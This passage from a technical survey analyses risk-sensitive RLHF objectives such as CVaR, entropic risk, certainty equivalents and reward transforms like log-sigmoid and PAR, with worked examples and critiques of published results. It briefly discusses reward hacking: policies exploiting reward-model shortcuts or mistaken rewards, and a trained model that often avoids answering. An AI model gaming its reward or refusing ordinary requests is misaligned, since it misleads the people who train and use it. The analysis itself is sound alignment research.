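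For CVaR, however, the Gibbs policy is no longer the only optimum. In the earlier case of two equally common copies of the running example, the second with every reward 5 higher, the Gibbs policy has returns of 1.319 on the first prompt and 6.319 on the second, so the pooled CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1.319. On the second prompt, the untrained reference policy has returns of 6, 7 and 2, all above 1.319. Using the reference policy on that prompt therefore leaves the pooled CVaR unchanged, even though it gives the harmful response 10 per cent of the time. Entropic risk keeps a unique optimum because its utility is strictly increasing everywhere.

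### Two training methods

Researchers have trained language models with both kinds of tail. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier method, Risk-Averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), as maximizing the CVaR of G within each prompt. But the RA-RLHF algorithm that Chaudhary and colleagues published ranks responses by the reward model's score alone, across a batch of different prompts.

| | RA-RLHF | Risk-conditioned RLHF |
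|---|---|---|
| Quantity that determines the tail | Reward without the penalty | Regularized return G |
| Quantity optimized on the tail | Regularized return G | Regularized return G |
| Tail taken over | A batch of 128 responses to different prompts | Responses to the same prompt, 32 per update |
| Risk level α | 0.4 or 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
| KL coefficient β | Adjusted during training, starting at 0.2 | 0.05 |
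| Tail reported in the results | The hardest prompts | The lowest-reward responses to each prompt |

### RA-RLHF

Selecting the worst responses by reward and then averaging G over them gives neither the CVaR of the reward nor the CVaR of G, so the invariance theorem does not cover this procedure. In the running example at α = 0.2, the worst fifth of responses by reward under the policy (0.2, 0.8, 0) consists entirely of A, which has a return of 2.83. That is more than twice the Gibbs policy's return of 1.319.

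But RA-RLHF does not follow the gradient of that objective. It takes the selected responses as given and runs PPO on them, using a critic to predict the return from each point in the text. The critic is an extra output added to the language model. At the Gibbs policy for the current β, an accurate critic predicts every return exactly. No return is then higher or lower than predicted, so PPO leaves the policy unchanged, whichever responses the ranking selects. The Gibbs policy is therefore a fixed point of RA-RLHF, as it is of ordinary RLHF.

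Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to write positive continuations of film reviews and non-toxic continuations of online comments and web text. Their tail scores are averages over the prompts that the reward model rates lowest, such as review openings with a sentiment score of −2.5 or less. Higher scores are better, and the brackets show standard deviations over three training seeds.

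| Task | RLHF, worst prompts | RA-RLHF, worst prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −1.161 (0.366) | −0.440 (0.514) |
| Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) | 1.693 (0.027) | 2.057 (0.058) |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 2.561 (0.077) | 2.834 (0.053) |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between seeds, but the gain on film reviews is only about twice its standard error. A single run with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J raised the score on the worst review prompts from −1.51 to −1.11.

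The average reward over all prompts also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on reviews and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on web text. At a given β, a fully trained RLHF policy maximizes the mean of G, so a policy with a higher mean reward must have a larger KL divergence from π_ref. So either the RLHF runs had not converged or RA-RLHF moved further from π_ref.

Both are plausible. Training on film reviews lasted 194 batches, about one pass through the data. A controller adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near a target of 6, but in RA-RLHF it measured the divergence only on the selected responses, so the two methods could end with different penalties. RA-RLHF also had higher perplexity on fixed samples of good text (47.4 against 44.3 on reviews), so it predicted ordinary text less well. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6,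 as a weaker penalty would also do.

The gradual schedule makes the final value of α a less likely explanation for the gains, because the number of selected responses is at its target only for the last 5 per cent of training. For most of the run, RA-RLHF is closer to ordinary RLHF with extra training on hard prompts. That extra training can help when the run is short, and the toxicity results suggest that it did. To tell whether the gains came from it or from a weaker penalty, we would need to compare RA-RLHF with ordinary RLHF at equal KL divergence.

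### Risk-conditioned RLHF

Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose the level of caution without retraining. They keep the base model's weights fixed and add five sets of small weight adjustments to its attention layers. A small gating network converts α into a mixture of the five. This adds 0.74 million parameters to Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model.

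Liu and colleagues state their objective as the CVaR of G for each prompt, averaged over prompts and values of α. By the invariance theorem, the best score an unrestricted policy can achieve is the average of β log Z over prompts at every α, and a policy that ignores α achieves it. They prove that training on a grid of risk levels approximates the whole frontier of best scores, but for an unrestricted policy that frontier is flat. They also illustrate the need for conditioning on α with a prompt that calls for a safe answer at low α, a balanced one at intermediate α and an unsafe one at high α. Under the stated objective, no prompt calls for different answers at different α unless something restricts the policy.

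The trained models' behavior nevertheless depends strongly on α. Liu and colleagues drew 64 responses to each prompt and averaged the rewards of the worst fifth, varying only the α given to the model. On Safe-RLHF, a set of prompts that invite harmful answers, the average fell from 8.55 at α = 0.16 to 6.12 at α = 0.46, with standard deviations below 0.2 over five seeds. On film reviews it fell from 0.66 to 0.50, but with standard deviations of about 0.2.

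Since the optimum is the same for all α, these differences must come from limited capacity, unfinished training or errors in estimating the gradient. One result suggests that training stopped well short of the optimum. The Gibbs policy reweights responses by an increasing function of reward, so the average reward over its worst fifth of responses, or any other worst fraction, can't be lower than under π_ref. Yet when Liu and colleagues trained an RA-RLHF model on film reviews at α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary RLHF, the worst fifth of its responses averaged 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the untrained model.

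The small β helps explain why α matters during training. With β = 0.05, making a response e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times rarer raises its return by only 0.5, while training raised the worst-fifth score on Safe-RLHF from −2.83 to 8.54. Until the policy is extremely concentrated, ranking responses by G is almost the same as ranking them by reward, so a low α focuses training on the worst answers. The increase in return from rarity, which makes all returns equal, becomes important only much later.

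The tests of model capacity almost directly check the theorem. With one set of adjustments instead of five, the gating network always gives that set a weight of 1, so the policy cannot depend on α. An unrestricted policy would lose nothing by not depending on α. The table gives average rewards over the worst responses on Safe-RLHF.

| Adjustment sets | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
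|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores α) | 7.34 | 8.21 | 8.60 | 8.68 |
| 5 | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| 16 | 8.57 | 8.74 | 9.11 | 9.24 |
| 32 | 8.49 | 8.67 | 9.03 | 9.12 |

The five-set model does better in practice at every level, but it also has five times as many added parameters, so the gain could come from conditioning or from capacity. Comparing it with a single set of 0.74 million parameters would show how much of the gain comes from knowing α.

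If limited capacity were the main cause, the effect of α should shrink in larger models. The paper also reports results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but these are hard to use as independent evidence. For the RA-RLHF models trained at a single α, all 20 Safe-RLHF averages are exactly 0.05 higher for the 2.8-billion-parameter model than for the 70-million-parameter model. On the other two benchmarks, the differences are exactly 0.01 and 0.005 in every entry. Separately trained models would not normally differ so uniformly when the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.2, so the pattern needs an explanation before anyone draws conclusions about scale.

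In the experiments, α focuses limited training on bad responses, and its influence should fade as training approaches the optimum. A developer who wants the risk level to affect the fully trained policy has to put the KL penalty outside the functional.

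## Uncertain reward for a single response: the implied reward as a certainty equivalent

In the previous section, the tool call made the reward of response B random, and the optimal policy was the same as if B had a single risk-adjusted reward. A response's reward can also be random because annotators value it differently, or because the reward model has too little data to score it reliably. If we apply the risk functional to each response separately and average the results over the policy, the implied reward is the response's certainty equivalent. The Gibbs formula then holds for any risk functional, but we cannot infer the certainty equivalents from ordinary preference votes.

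### A fixed score for each response

Let R(y) be the random reward of response y, and let c(y) = ρ(R(y)) be its certainty equivalent. The objective is

E_π[c(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Since c(y) does not depend on the policy, the reward term is linear in π, and the standard derivation applies with c in place of r:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(c(y)/β) / Z.

The implied reward is therefore c(y), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The solution is unique for every β, whether or not ρ is concave, so this objective does not have the local optima of the earlier risk-averse objectives.

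Suppose a prompt has two responses, D and E, each with reference probability 0.5. Ninety per cent of annotators score D at 3, and the other 10 per cent score it at −6, perhaps because they find it offensive. Everyone scores E at 2. With β = 2, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Functional applied to each response | c(D) | c(E) | π*(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2.1 | 2 | 51.2% |
| Entropic, θ = 0.5 | −1.585 | 2 | 14.3% |
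| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −1.5 | 2 | 14.8% |
| Lowest score | −6 | 2 | 1.8% |

D's mean is higher by 0.1. At θ = 0.5, however, the entropic value of D is −2 log(0.9 exp(−1.5) + 0.1 exp(3)) = −1.585, which is about 3.6 below that of E. Very little risk aversion is needed to reverse the ranking, since E overtakes D once θ exceeds about 0.026.

### Gaussian rewards and ensembles

If R(y) is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, then E[exp(−θR)] = exp(−θm + θ²v/2), and the entropic certainty equivalent is exactly

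c(y) = m − θv/2.

CVaR penalizes the standard deviation instead. At α = 0.1, it equals m − 1.755√v.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the entropic form by applying the KL duality to each response's reward distribution. It sets θ = 1/β, which makes the optimal policy proportional to π_ref(y)/E[exp(−R(y)/β)]. This policy multiplies each reference probability by the harmonic mean of exp(R/β), whereas a risk-neutral policy uses the geometric mean. The paper also gives a Bayesian derivation, which treats exp(R/β) as the likelihood that a response is optimal. This derivation leads to the arithmetic mean, which favours uncertain responses. At β = 2, it gives D an implied reward of 2.79, above its mean of 2.1.

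Setting θ = 1/β removes one parameter, but it also ties the degree of risk aversion to how far the policy can move from π_ref. If a developer lowers β to 0.1 to let the policy move further, θ rises to 10 and D's value falls to −5.77, almost its lowest score. The paper acknowledges that θ and 1/β need not be equal.

The entropic formula also covers three common ways to combine the scores of several reward models. It is close to the average when θ is near zero, close to the minimum when θ is very large, and equal to the average minus a multiple of the variance when the scores are Gaussian. The Gaussian formula can be badly wrong for a split like D's. At θ = 0.5 it values D at 0.28 instead of −1.585, and for θ above 2.2 it gives a value below −6, the lowest score anyone gave. The paper still recommends the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive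 to a single low score. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble, with a relative error of about 71 per cent for five models.

### Lower confidence bounds

Sometimes we know only that the reward lies within κ(y) of an estimate r̂(y). The worst case is then r̂(y) − κ(y), and this lower bound is the implied reward. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use this rule for preference data with uneven coverage. Their policy is

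π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((r̂(y) − κ(y))/β),

which is the ordinary DPO policy multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β) and normalized. A developer can therefore adjust an existing DPO model without retraining it.

Ahmed and colleagues compute κ from a graph that links two responses if annotators have compared them. A response that has been compared with the rest only a few times has a large κ. Suppose annotators compared A with B 100 times and B with C only 5 times. If we scale κ so that C's value is 1, A's is 0.54 and B's is 0.51. Only differences in κ affect the policy, so the rule lowers C by 0.46 relative to A.

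The data give a joint confidence region for all the rewards, an ellipsoid. Ahmed and colleagues replace it with a separate interval for each response, which allows every reward to be at its lowest value at once. This is more pessimistic than necessary given the data, but it keeps the Gibbs formula. With the ellipsoid, the worst-case rewards would depend on the policy, so the score would change with π, as it did when risk was over the policy's responses. With an ensemble, we can likewise take the lowest score for each response separately, or score every response with the single model that is worst for the policy as a whole.

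In a gridworld test with uneven comparisons, the robust policy earned 0.609 on average, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73 per cent less often. The test on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model is less informative. Preference accuracy was 58 per cent with and without the adjustment. The uncertainty score came from the margin between a preferred and a rejected answer, so it describes the pair, but the formula needs a separate κ for each response. A score shared by both answers cancels when the policy is normalized.

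### One functional for all the randomness

We could instead apply ρ once, to the combined randomness of the policy's choice and the reward. For entropic risk this gives

−(1/θ) log Σ π(y) E[exp(−θR(y))] = −(1/θ) log Σ π(y) exp(−θc(y)).

We therefore do the calculation in two stages, first finding each response's certainty equivalent and then taking the entropic risk of those values over the policy's responses. The implied reward is the exponential transform from the section on entropic risk, with c in place of r. In the example at θ = 0.5 and β = 2, the probability of D falls to 0.8 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent when we average the certainty equivalents.

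CVaR does not split in this way. A policy that answers D or E with equal probability gets a reward of −6 with probability 0.05, 2 with probability 0.5 and 3 with probability 0.45. At α = 0.2, its CVaR is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, (0.05 × (−6) + 0.15 × 2)/0.2 = 0. If D is replaced with a response whose reward is always −1.5, which is also D's CVaR, the policy's CVaR falls from 0 to −1.5. The CVaR of each response is therefore not enough to compute the CVaR of the policy.

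The reason is that the worst fifth of all outcomes does not contain a fifth of each response's outcomes. In the original mixture it contains the worst 10 per cent of D's and 30 per cent of E's. In general, CVaR evaluates each response at its own level, and these levels depend on the other responses and on the policy. The optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(−E[(η* − R(y))₊]/(αβ)),

so the implied reward is a response's expected shortfall below a threshold shared by all responses, with a minus sign and divided by α. In the example, η* is 2 and D has a probability of 11.9 per cent.

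*Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (2017) gives another counterexample for CVaR, which it calls average value-at-risk. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that entropic risk is essentially the only exception. They consider monotone, shift-invariant functionals that depend only on the overall distribution and assign some risk to any possible loss. If such a functional always splits into two stages, it must be the expectation, the worst case, or entropic risk for some θ. The theorem was previously known for infinitely many stages.

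We can also define the objective by the two-stage calculation, as in the recursive construction of *Dynamic risk measures* (2010). For CVaR, we first find c(D) = −1.5 and c(E) = 2, and then take the CVaR of those values over the policy. For the equal mixture, this gives −1.5, which is more cautious than the direct value of 0.

### What votes leave out

If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own scores, D beats E in a share of votes equal to

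0.9 σ(1) + 0.1 σ(−8) = 0.658.

The vote is therefore about 66 to 34 in favour of D. DPO turns this into an implied reward gap of log(0.658/0.342) = 0.654 and, at β = 2, gives D a probability of 58 per cent. This gap exaggerates D's advantage in mean reward and reverses the entropic ranking.

More pooled comparisons would not reveal the certainty equivalent, because populations with different certainty equivalents can produce the same split. In the original population, D's certainty equivalent is 3.585 below E's. If everyone instead scored D at 2.654 and E at 2, it would be 0.654 above E's, but the votes would still split 66–34.

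Anonymous comparisons do not determine the mean reward either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method can learn even the ranking by average reward from them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this can reduce average utility, with utility set to zero at the bottom of the reward range. If each user supplies one comparison and rewards span 9 logits, as D's do, then for some populations the best policy has about 4.5 times the average utility of whatever policy a method learns. For RLHF and DPO with a limit on the KL divergence, this ratio can grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

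### Data that would reveal the certainty equivalent

Asking the same person twice can distinguish the two populations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates lasting differences between people from inconsistency within each person. In both populations, two votes from different annotators disagree 45.0 per cent of the time. Two votes from the same annotator disagree 35.4 per cent of the time in the split population, but still 45.0 per cent in the uniform one. The lasting component is about 0.19 on the paper's scale. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 would take roughly 370 repeated pairs for this one comparison, so in practice a model would have to share information across prompts. The method assumes that repeated votes are independent given the person's views. If annotators remember their first answer, the method overstates lasting disagreement.

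Some votes may come from people who have no preference but must choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that a 66–34 split is compatible with anywhere from none to 68 per cent of votes coming from such people. Letting people abstain measures that share directly.

Repeated votes show that people disagree, but provide little information about how strongly. Suppose the dissenting annotators score D at −3 instead of −6. D's certainty equivalent rises from −1.585 to 0.865, but its vote share rises only from 65.80 to 65.86 per cent, and repeated votes disagree 35.5 per cent of the time instead of 35.4. The changes are small because these annotators almost always choose E in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes a variance estimate based on pairs of labels from the same person, but the estimate relies on a linear approximation to the logistic function. Here it would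 give a variance of 0.77 for the reward gap between D and E, while the true variance is 7.29.

The mean can be recovered if every type of annotator labels each pair. Under Bradley–Terry, when a panel is unanimous, the log-odds that it chose D over E are the sum of its members' reward gaps. For nine annotators from the majority and one dissenter, the sum is 9 × 1 − 8 = 1, which is ten times the average gap of 0.1. But only about 27 panels in a million would be unanimous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that recovers the right policy must discard all panels that are not unanimous.

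The certainty equivalent also requires scores that are comparable between people, because risk aversion across people depends on who is worst off. Comparisons don't provide such scores, since they leave a separate constant undetermined for each annotator. If the dissenters' scores for both responses were 8 higher, they would score D at 2 and E at 10 and vote as before, but the certainty equivalents at θ = 0.5 would become 2.87 for D and 2.21 for E, reversing the ranking. The ranking by expectation would not change, because shifting one group's scores changes the average of every response by the same amount.

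One solution is to use reference responses that everyone values equally and whose scores we know. Suppose one of these has a score of −5. D would beat it in 92.7 per cent of votes if the dissenters score D at −6, but in 98.8 per cent if they score it at −3. With enough reference responses at different levels, even anonymous votes determine the whole distribution of scores for D, because the vote share against a reference with score t is the probability that a random annotator's score plus logistic noise exceeds t. For θ below 1, we can take the entropic value of that noisy score and correct for the noise by adding

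(1/θ) log(πθ/sin(πθ)),

where π is the number 3.14159…, not the policy. At θ = 0.5 the correction is 0.903. Finding responses that everyone values equally may be difficult.

Ratings on a common scale are a more direct solution, provided people use the scale in the same way. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for such cardinal feedback with an example in which two people agree about which response is better on every prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. If one model is better on the first prompt and another on the second, the two people prefer different models. Data that record only which response is better would be the same for both people.

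Once we have certainty equivalents, we can train the policy with the same least-squares fit as for a known reward. The target is c(y1) − c(y2), and we don't need to estimate a threshold.

### Uncertainty from scarce comparisons

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) estimates the spread from the number of comparisons. Its method, UA-PbRL, treats comparisons as votes on whether a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is better than average. A neural network predicts a Beta distribution for each trajectory's probability of winning, which is narrower when the trajectory has more votes. The method uses this distribution as the prior when it fits rewards to the preferences. A second network then predicts a normal distribution for the reward at each step, and the policy maximizes the CVaR of the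 total reward.

The spread here comes from limited data, not from disagreement between people. If E were the average response in the earlier example, 100 votes on D against E would give a standard deviation of about 0.21 for D's reward, and 10,000 votes would reduce it to 0.02. The standard deviation of the annotators' own scores for D is 2.7, however many people vote.

Xu and colleagues tested UA-PbRL on mazes and simulated robots. The table compares it with standard preference-based reinforcement learning, which fits a single reward. The brackets show standard deviations over four seeds.

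| Task | Reward in the worst tenth, standard | Reward in the worst tenth, UA-PbRL | Steps in risky areas, standard | Steps in risky areas, UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | −60.0 (0.0) | −16.6 (58.9) | 272.7 | 86.1 |
| Maze 2 | 42.3 (16.7) | 53.1 (10.5) | 121.2 | 5.2 |
| Maze 3 | 22.7 (51.7) | 48.9 (55.1) | 71.1 | 27.7 |
| Ant robot | −3,092 (64) | −2,215 (99) | 58.4 | 21.8 |
| Swimmer robot | −4,513 (432) | −3,498 (231) | 332.9 | 113.6 |

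The reward gains are clear for the robots but uncertain for the mazes. UA-PbRL's average reward was slightly higher than the standard method's in the mazes and slightly lower for the robots. The learned prior and the CVaR objective both contributed. On the Ant task, the worst-tenth reward was −2,577 when a uniform prior replaced the learned one, and −2,635 when the policy maximized expected reward instead of CVaR.

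In the experiments, risky areas produced more varied trajectories, so each trajectory had fewer comparisons. This favoured the method because scarce data then indicated real danger. Xu and colleagues argue that the same holds for harmful text, which is rare in training data, and they report safer answers from two language models on 280 test prompts. But the method would give a good but unusual answer the same penalty.

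They also give time consistency as one reason for using CVaR, but CVaR at a fixed level is not time-consistent, as the example of D and E shows. Their algorithm works around this with a running threshold, similar to the budget of Wang and colleagues.

### Choosing among sampled answers

*DARC* (Zou, Chen et al., 2026) applies the entropic certainty equivalent without training. The method generates several answers to a prompt, estimates the certainty equivalent of each, and returns the answer with the highest estimate. This selection rule is the limit of the Gibbs policy, restricted to the sampled answers, as β goes to zero. A variant, DARC-ε, takes all answers within ε of the best value and returns the one with the least disagreement.

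When several people have rated each answer, the estimate uses their ratings directly. Otherwise, DARC rewrites the answer in several ways that preserve its style, scores each version with a reward model, and uses the variation in these scores as a substitute for human disagreement. The rank correlation between this variation and human disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. Using the variation in scores identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance. Scoring the rewritten answers added about 1.5 to 3.2 per cent to response time.

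Zou and colleagues compared DARC with choosing the answer that has the highest estimated mean, using human ratings on a benchmark of general questions.

| Prompts | Selection rule | Mean rating | Spread among raters | Mean over the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All | DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| All | DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most disputed fifth | Highest mean | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
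| Most disputed fifth | DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| Most disputed fifth | DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

DARC-ε raised the mean rating by 0.13 on the least disputed fifth of prompts and by 1.04 on the most disputed fifth. Risk aversion alone can't explain an increase in the mean, because no rule can beat choosing the answer with the highest true mean. The baseline's estimates must have been wrong, and they were probably most inflated for answers with a large spread. These results support DARC as protection against scoring errors, but they don't show how it handles a case like D, where the mean is correct and a minority strongly objects.

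DARC can also combine several reward models by computing an entropic value for each and then taking the entropic risk of those values with a separate parameter, γ. By the two-stage property, setting γ = θ is the same as pooling all the scores. A larger γ makes DARC more cautious about errors in the reward models but not about disagreement among raters. With three reward models, DARC-ε's answer scored higher than the baseline's on 296 of 500 prompts and lower on 36.

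Small panels of raters remain a problem for any of these estimates. With five raters per answer, 59 per cent of panels will include nobody who scores D at −6, and in those cases DARC will choose D over E.

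## Fixed reward transformations and the risk attitudes they express

In the previous section, each response had a fixed score because its certainty equivalent depended only on its own uncertain reward. We can also get fixed scores from known rewards, by choosing an increasing function u before training and maximizing

E_π[u(r(y))] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

As with certainty equivalents, the solution is the Gibbs policy for the fixed score:

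π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(u(r(y))/β) / Z.

The implied reward is u(r), up to a constant for each prompt, and the optimum is unique whatever the shape of u. A risk functional over the policy's responses also gives a transformed reward, but that transform depends on the trained policy's quantile or certainty equivalent.

### Curvature as risk aversion

Economists measure the risk aversion of a utility function u by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′. For a small spread of rewards, the certainty equivalent is about the mean minus half this coefficient times the variance, so the coefficient has the same role as θ in entropic risk. The exponential utility −exp(−θr)/θ has coefficient θ at every reward level. Other utility functions can be risk-averse at some reward levels and risk-neutral or risk-seeking at others.

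Multiplying u by a constant k leaves the curvature unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by k. Two transforms are therefore best compared at the same KL divergence rather than at the same β.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive a transform from the goal of sampling only good responses. Let p(good | y) be the probability that response y is good. By Bayes' rule, the reference policy conditioned on a good response is proportional to π_ref(y) p(good | y). They allow stronger or weaker selection by raising the probability to a power:

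π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p(good | y)^(1/β).

This is the Gibbs policy for the score u = log p(good | y).

If annotators label single responses as good or bad, a reward model trained on the labels estimates the log-odds of "good", and the score is log σ(r). With Bradley–Terry rewards, only the gap between two of them is a log-odds, so Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response, whose reward is r_ref. The score becomes

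u(r) = log σ(r − r_ref).

At β = 1, we could sample from the resulting policy without training. We draw a response from π_ref, ask an annotator to compare it with the reference response, and return it if it wins. In the running example, with A as the reference response, 54 per cent of draws win, and the policy is (0.459, 0.537, 0.003). At β = 1/2, a response would have to win two independent comparisons.

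The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability of losing to the reference response. Its curvature relative to its slope, which measures risk aversion, is σ(r − r_ref), the probability of winning, so risk aversion rises from 0 to 1 as responses improve. Far below the reference, the function is almost a straight line of slope 1, and the policy treats differences between bad responses as it would under standard training. Far above the reference, the function approaches an exponential utility with θ = 1, and further improvements barely increase the transformed reward.

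| Response | r − r_ref | log σ(r − r_ref) | Slope | Curvature | π* at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| B | 1 | −0.313 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.482 |
| C | −4 | −4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

At β = 2, the harmful response C has a probability of 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent under the standard Gibbs policy. The transform's slopes are all below 1, so it weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. B's implied reward exceeds A's by 0.38 instead of 1, and A's exceeds C's by 3.32 instead of 4. Lowering β to 1.14 gives the same KL divergence as the standard policy, 0.098, and reduces C's probability to 0.5 per cent. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also needed smaller KL coefficients to reach the same divergence in their experiments.

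The reference response also makes a preference loss possible. Its own score is log(1/2), whatever the rewards are, and this fixes the constant that a non-linear transform normally leaves in the loss. With l for the log-ratio log(π*/π_ref), we get

p(y ≻ y_ref) = ½ exp(β(l(y) − l(y_ref))).

In the table, B's log-ratio exceeds A's by 0.190, and ½ exp(0.380) = 0.731, which is the correct probability. We can recover every reward gap from such probabilities without estimating Z or generating text. The formula requires β(l(y) − l(y_ref)) to stay below log 2, a limit like the one on the entropic loss. It also requires a reference response for each prompt, not just a reference reward.

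### Early results

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the transform in 2024 on a small PaLM 2 model, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of reward among the starting model's responses to the prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence, according to both automated judges. At matched divergence, it produced fewer very low and very high rewards. The resulting models also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly.

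Neither half of the transform helped alone. Subtracting r_ref does not change the optimal policy, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting anything lowered performance.

The transform also changes how rewards for different qualities combine. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum of two log-sigmoids is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each quality, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the first is good in both respects with probability 0.81 and the second with probability about 0.45. *CSPF* (2026) still uses the summed log-sigmoid as a baseline for combining reward models.

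### A fixed reference or a moving one

Putting the same function into an optimized certainty equivalent shows what a fixed reference changes. The utility needs slope 1 at zero, so it becomes 2 log(2σ(t)), and doubling the KL coefficient keeps the trade-off the same. Because the slopes must average one, the trained policy beats the threshold η* exactly half the time, so the threshold rises as the policy improves. In the running example, with β as the coefficient before doubling, η* is 1.47 at β = 2 and 1.71 at β = 0.5. With A as a fixed reference, the threshold stays at 1, and the two policies beat it 60 and 65 per cent of the time.

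A fixed threshold protects better against errors at the top of the reward scale. Entropic risk and CVaR gave only limited protection against the worthless fourth response, whose reference probability is one in a million, because their thresholds can rise with its mistaken reward. Under the fixed log-sigmoid, no score exceeds zero, so at β = 2 the policy gives the worthless response at most 1.4 times in a million, however large the mistake.

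The protection weakens as β falls. Below β = 0.024, even a bounded advantage over B outweighs the worthless response's rarity, so a large enough mistake again makes that response the most likely one.

### Other curves

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the sigmoid without the logarithm in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The score is the probability that a response beats one from the starting model, averaged over ten such reference responses in their main experiments. With one reference response, the curvature is 2σ(r − r_ref) − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so PAR is risk-averse when r is above r_ref and risk-seeking when it is below.

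*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses a curve from economic theory. The preferred version is a straight line of slope 2 below a threshold τ and log(r − τ + 1) above it. The curvature of the log section falls from 1 towards 0 as rewards rise. The slope drops from 2 to 1 at τ, and this kink adds risk aversion there.

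The next table applies these curves to the running example, with A's reward as the reference or threshold. Each β gives the same KL divergence as the standard Gibbs policy.

| Score | β | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (standard Gibbs) | 2 | 0.426 | 0.562 | 0.012 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.14 | 0.470 | 0.525 | 0.005 |
| Sigmoid, as in PAR | 0.364 | 0.390 | 0.589 | 0.021 |
| Logarithm with a kink | 2.48 | 0.484 | 0.512 | 0.004 |

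C is almost twice as likely under the sigmoid as under standard training. C is 4 logits worse than A, but the sigmoid is nearly flat at that level, so C scores only 0.48 lower.

PAR nevertheless did best in Fu and colleagues' comparison, in which they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one epoch. The length-corrected win rates below are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by another language model.

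| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse seen with unchanged rewards, but its win rate still declined during training and ended below the starting model's 50 per cent. Curvature cannot be the main explanation for the ranking, because min-max rescaling came close to PAR even though it is linear and so, at any moment, only strengthens the KL penalty. Clipping failed completely. It bounds the reward, but its ceiling can rise with the policy's own rewards. A fixed ceiling did help in a separate test.

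The KL coefficient in these runs was 0.005. In the running example, a coefficient this low makes the best policy under either sigmoid curve produce the mistaken fourth response, which is worthless. PAR's advantage is therefore more likely to come from how training proceeds than from the policy it would eventually reach. Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage to bounded rewards, which make the critic's predictions more stable, and say that PAR mainly gives developers more time to stop training before quality falls. PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no critic.

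Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the helpfulness reward unchanged. An automated judge preferred their model on harmlessness in 75 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. The figure was 61 per cent with ties counted as half, which implies that more than half of the comparisons were ties. Helpfulness was almost unchanged, at 52 per cent. The kink at the threshold mattered more than the smooth curvature above it. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line made little difference, whereas removing the extra slope below the threshold made the model much less helpful, because it often avoided answering.

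### InfAlign: risk attitudes about rank

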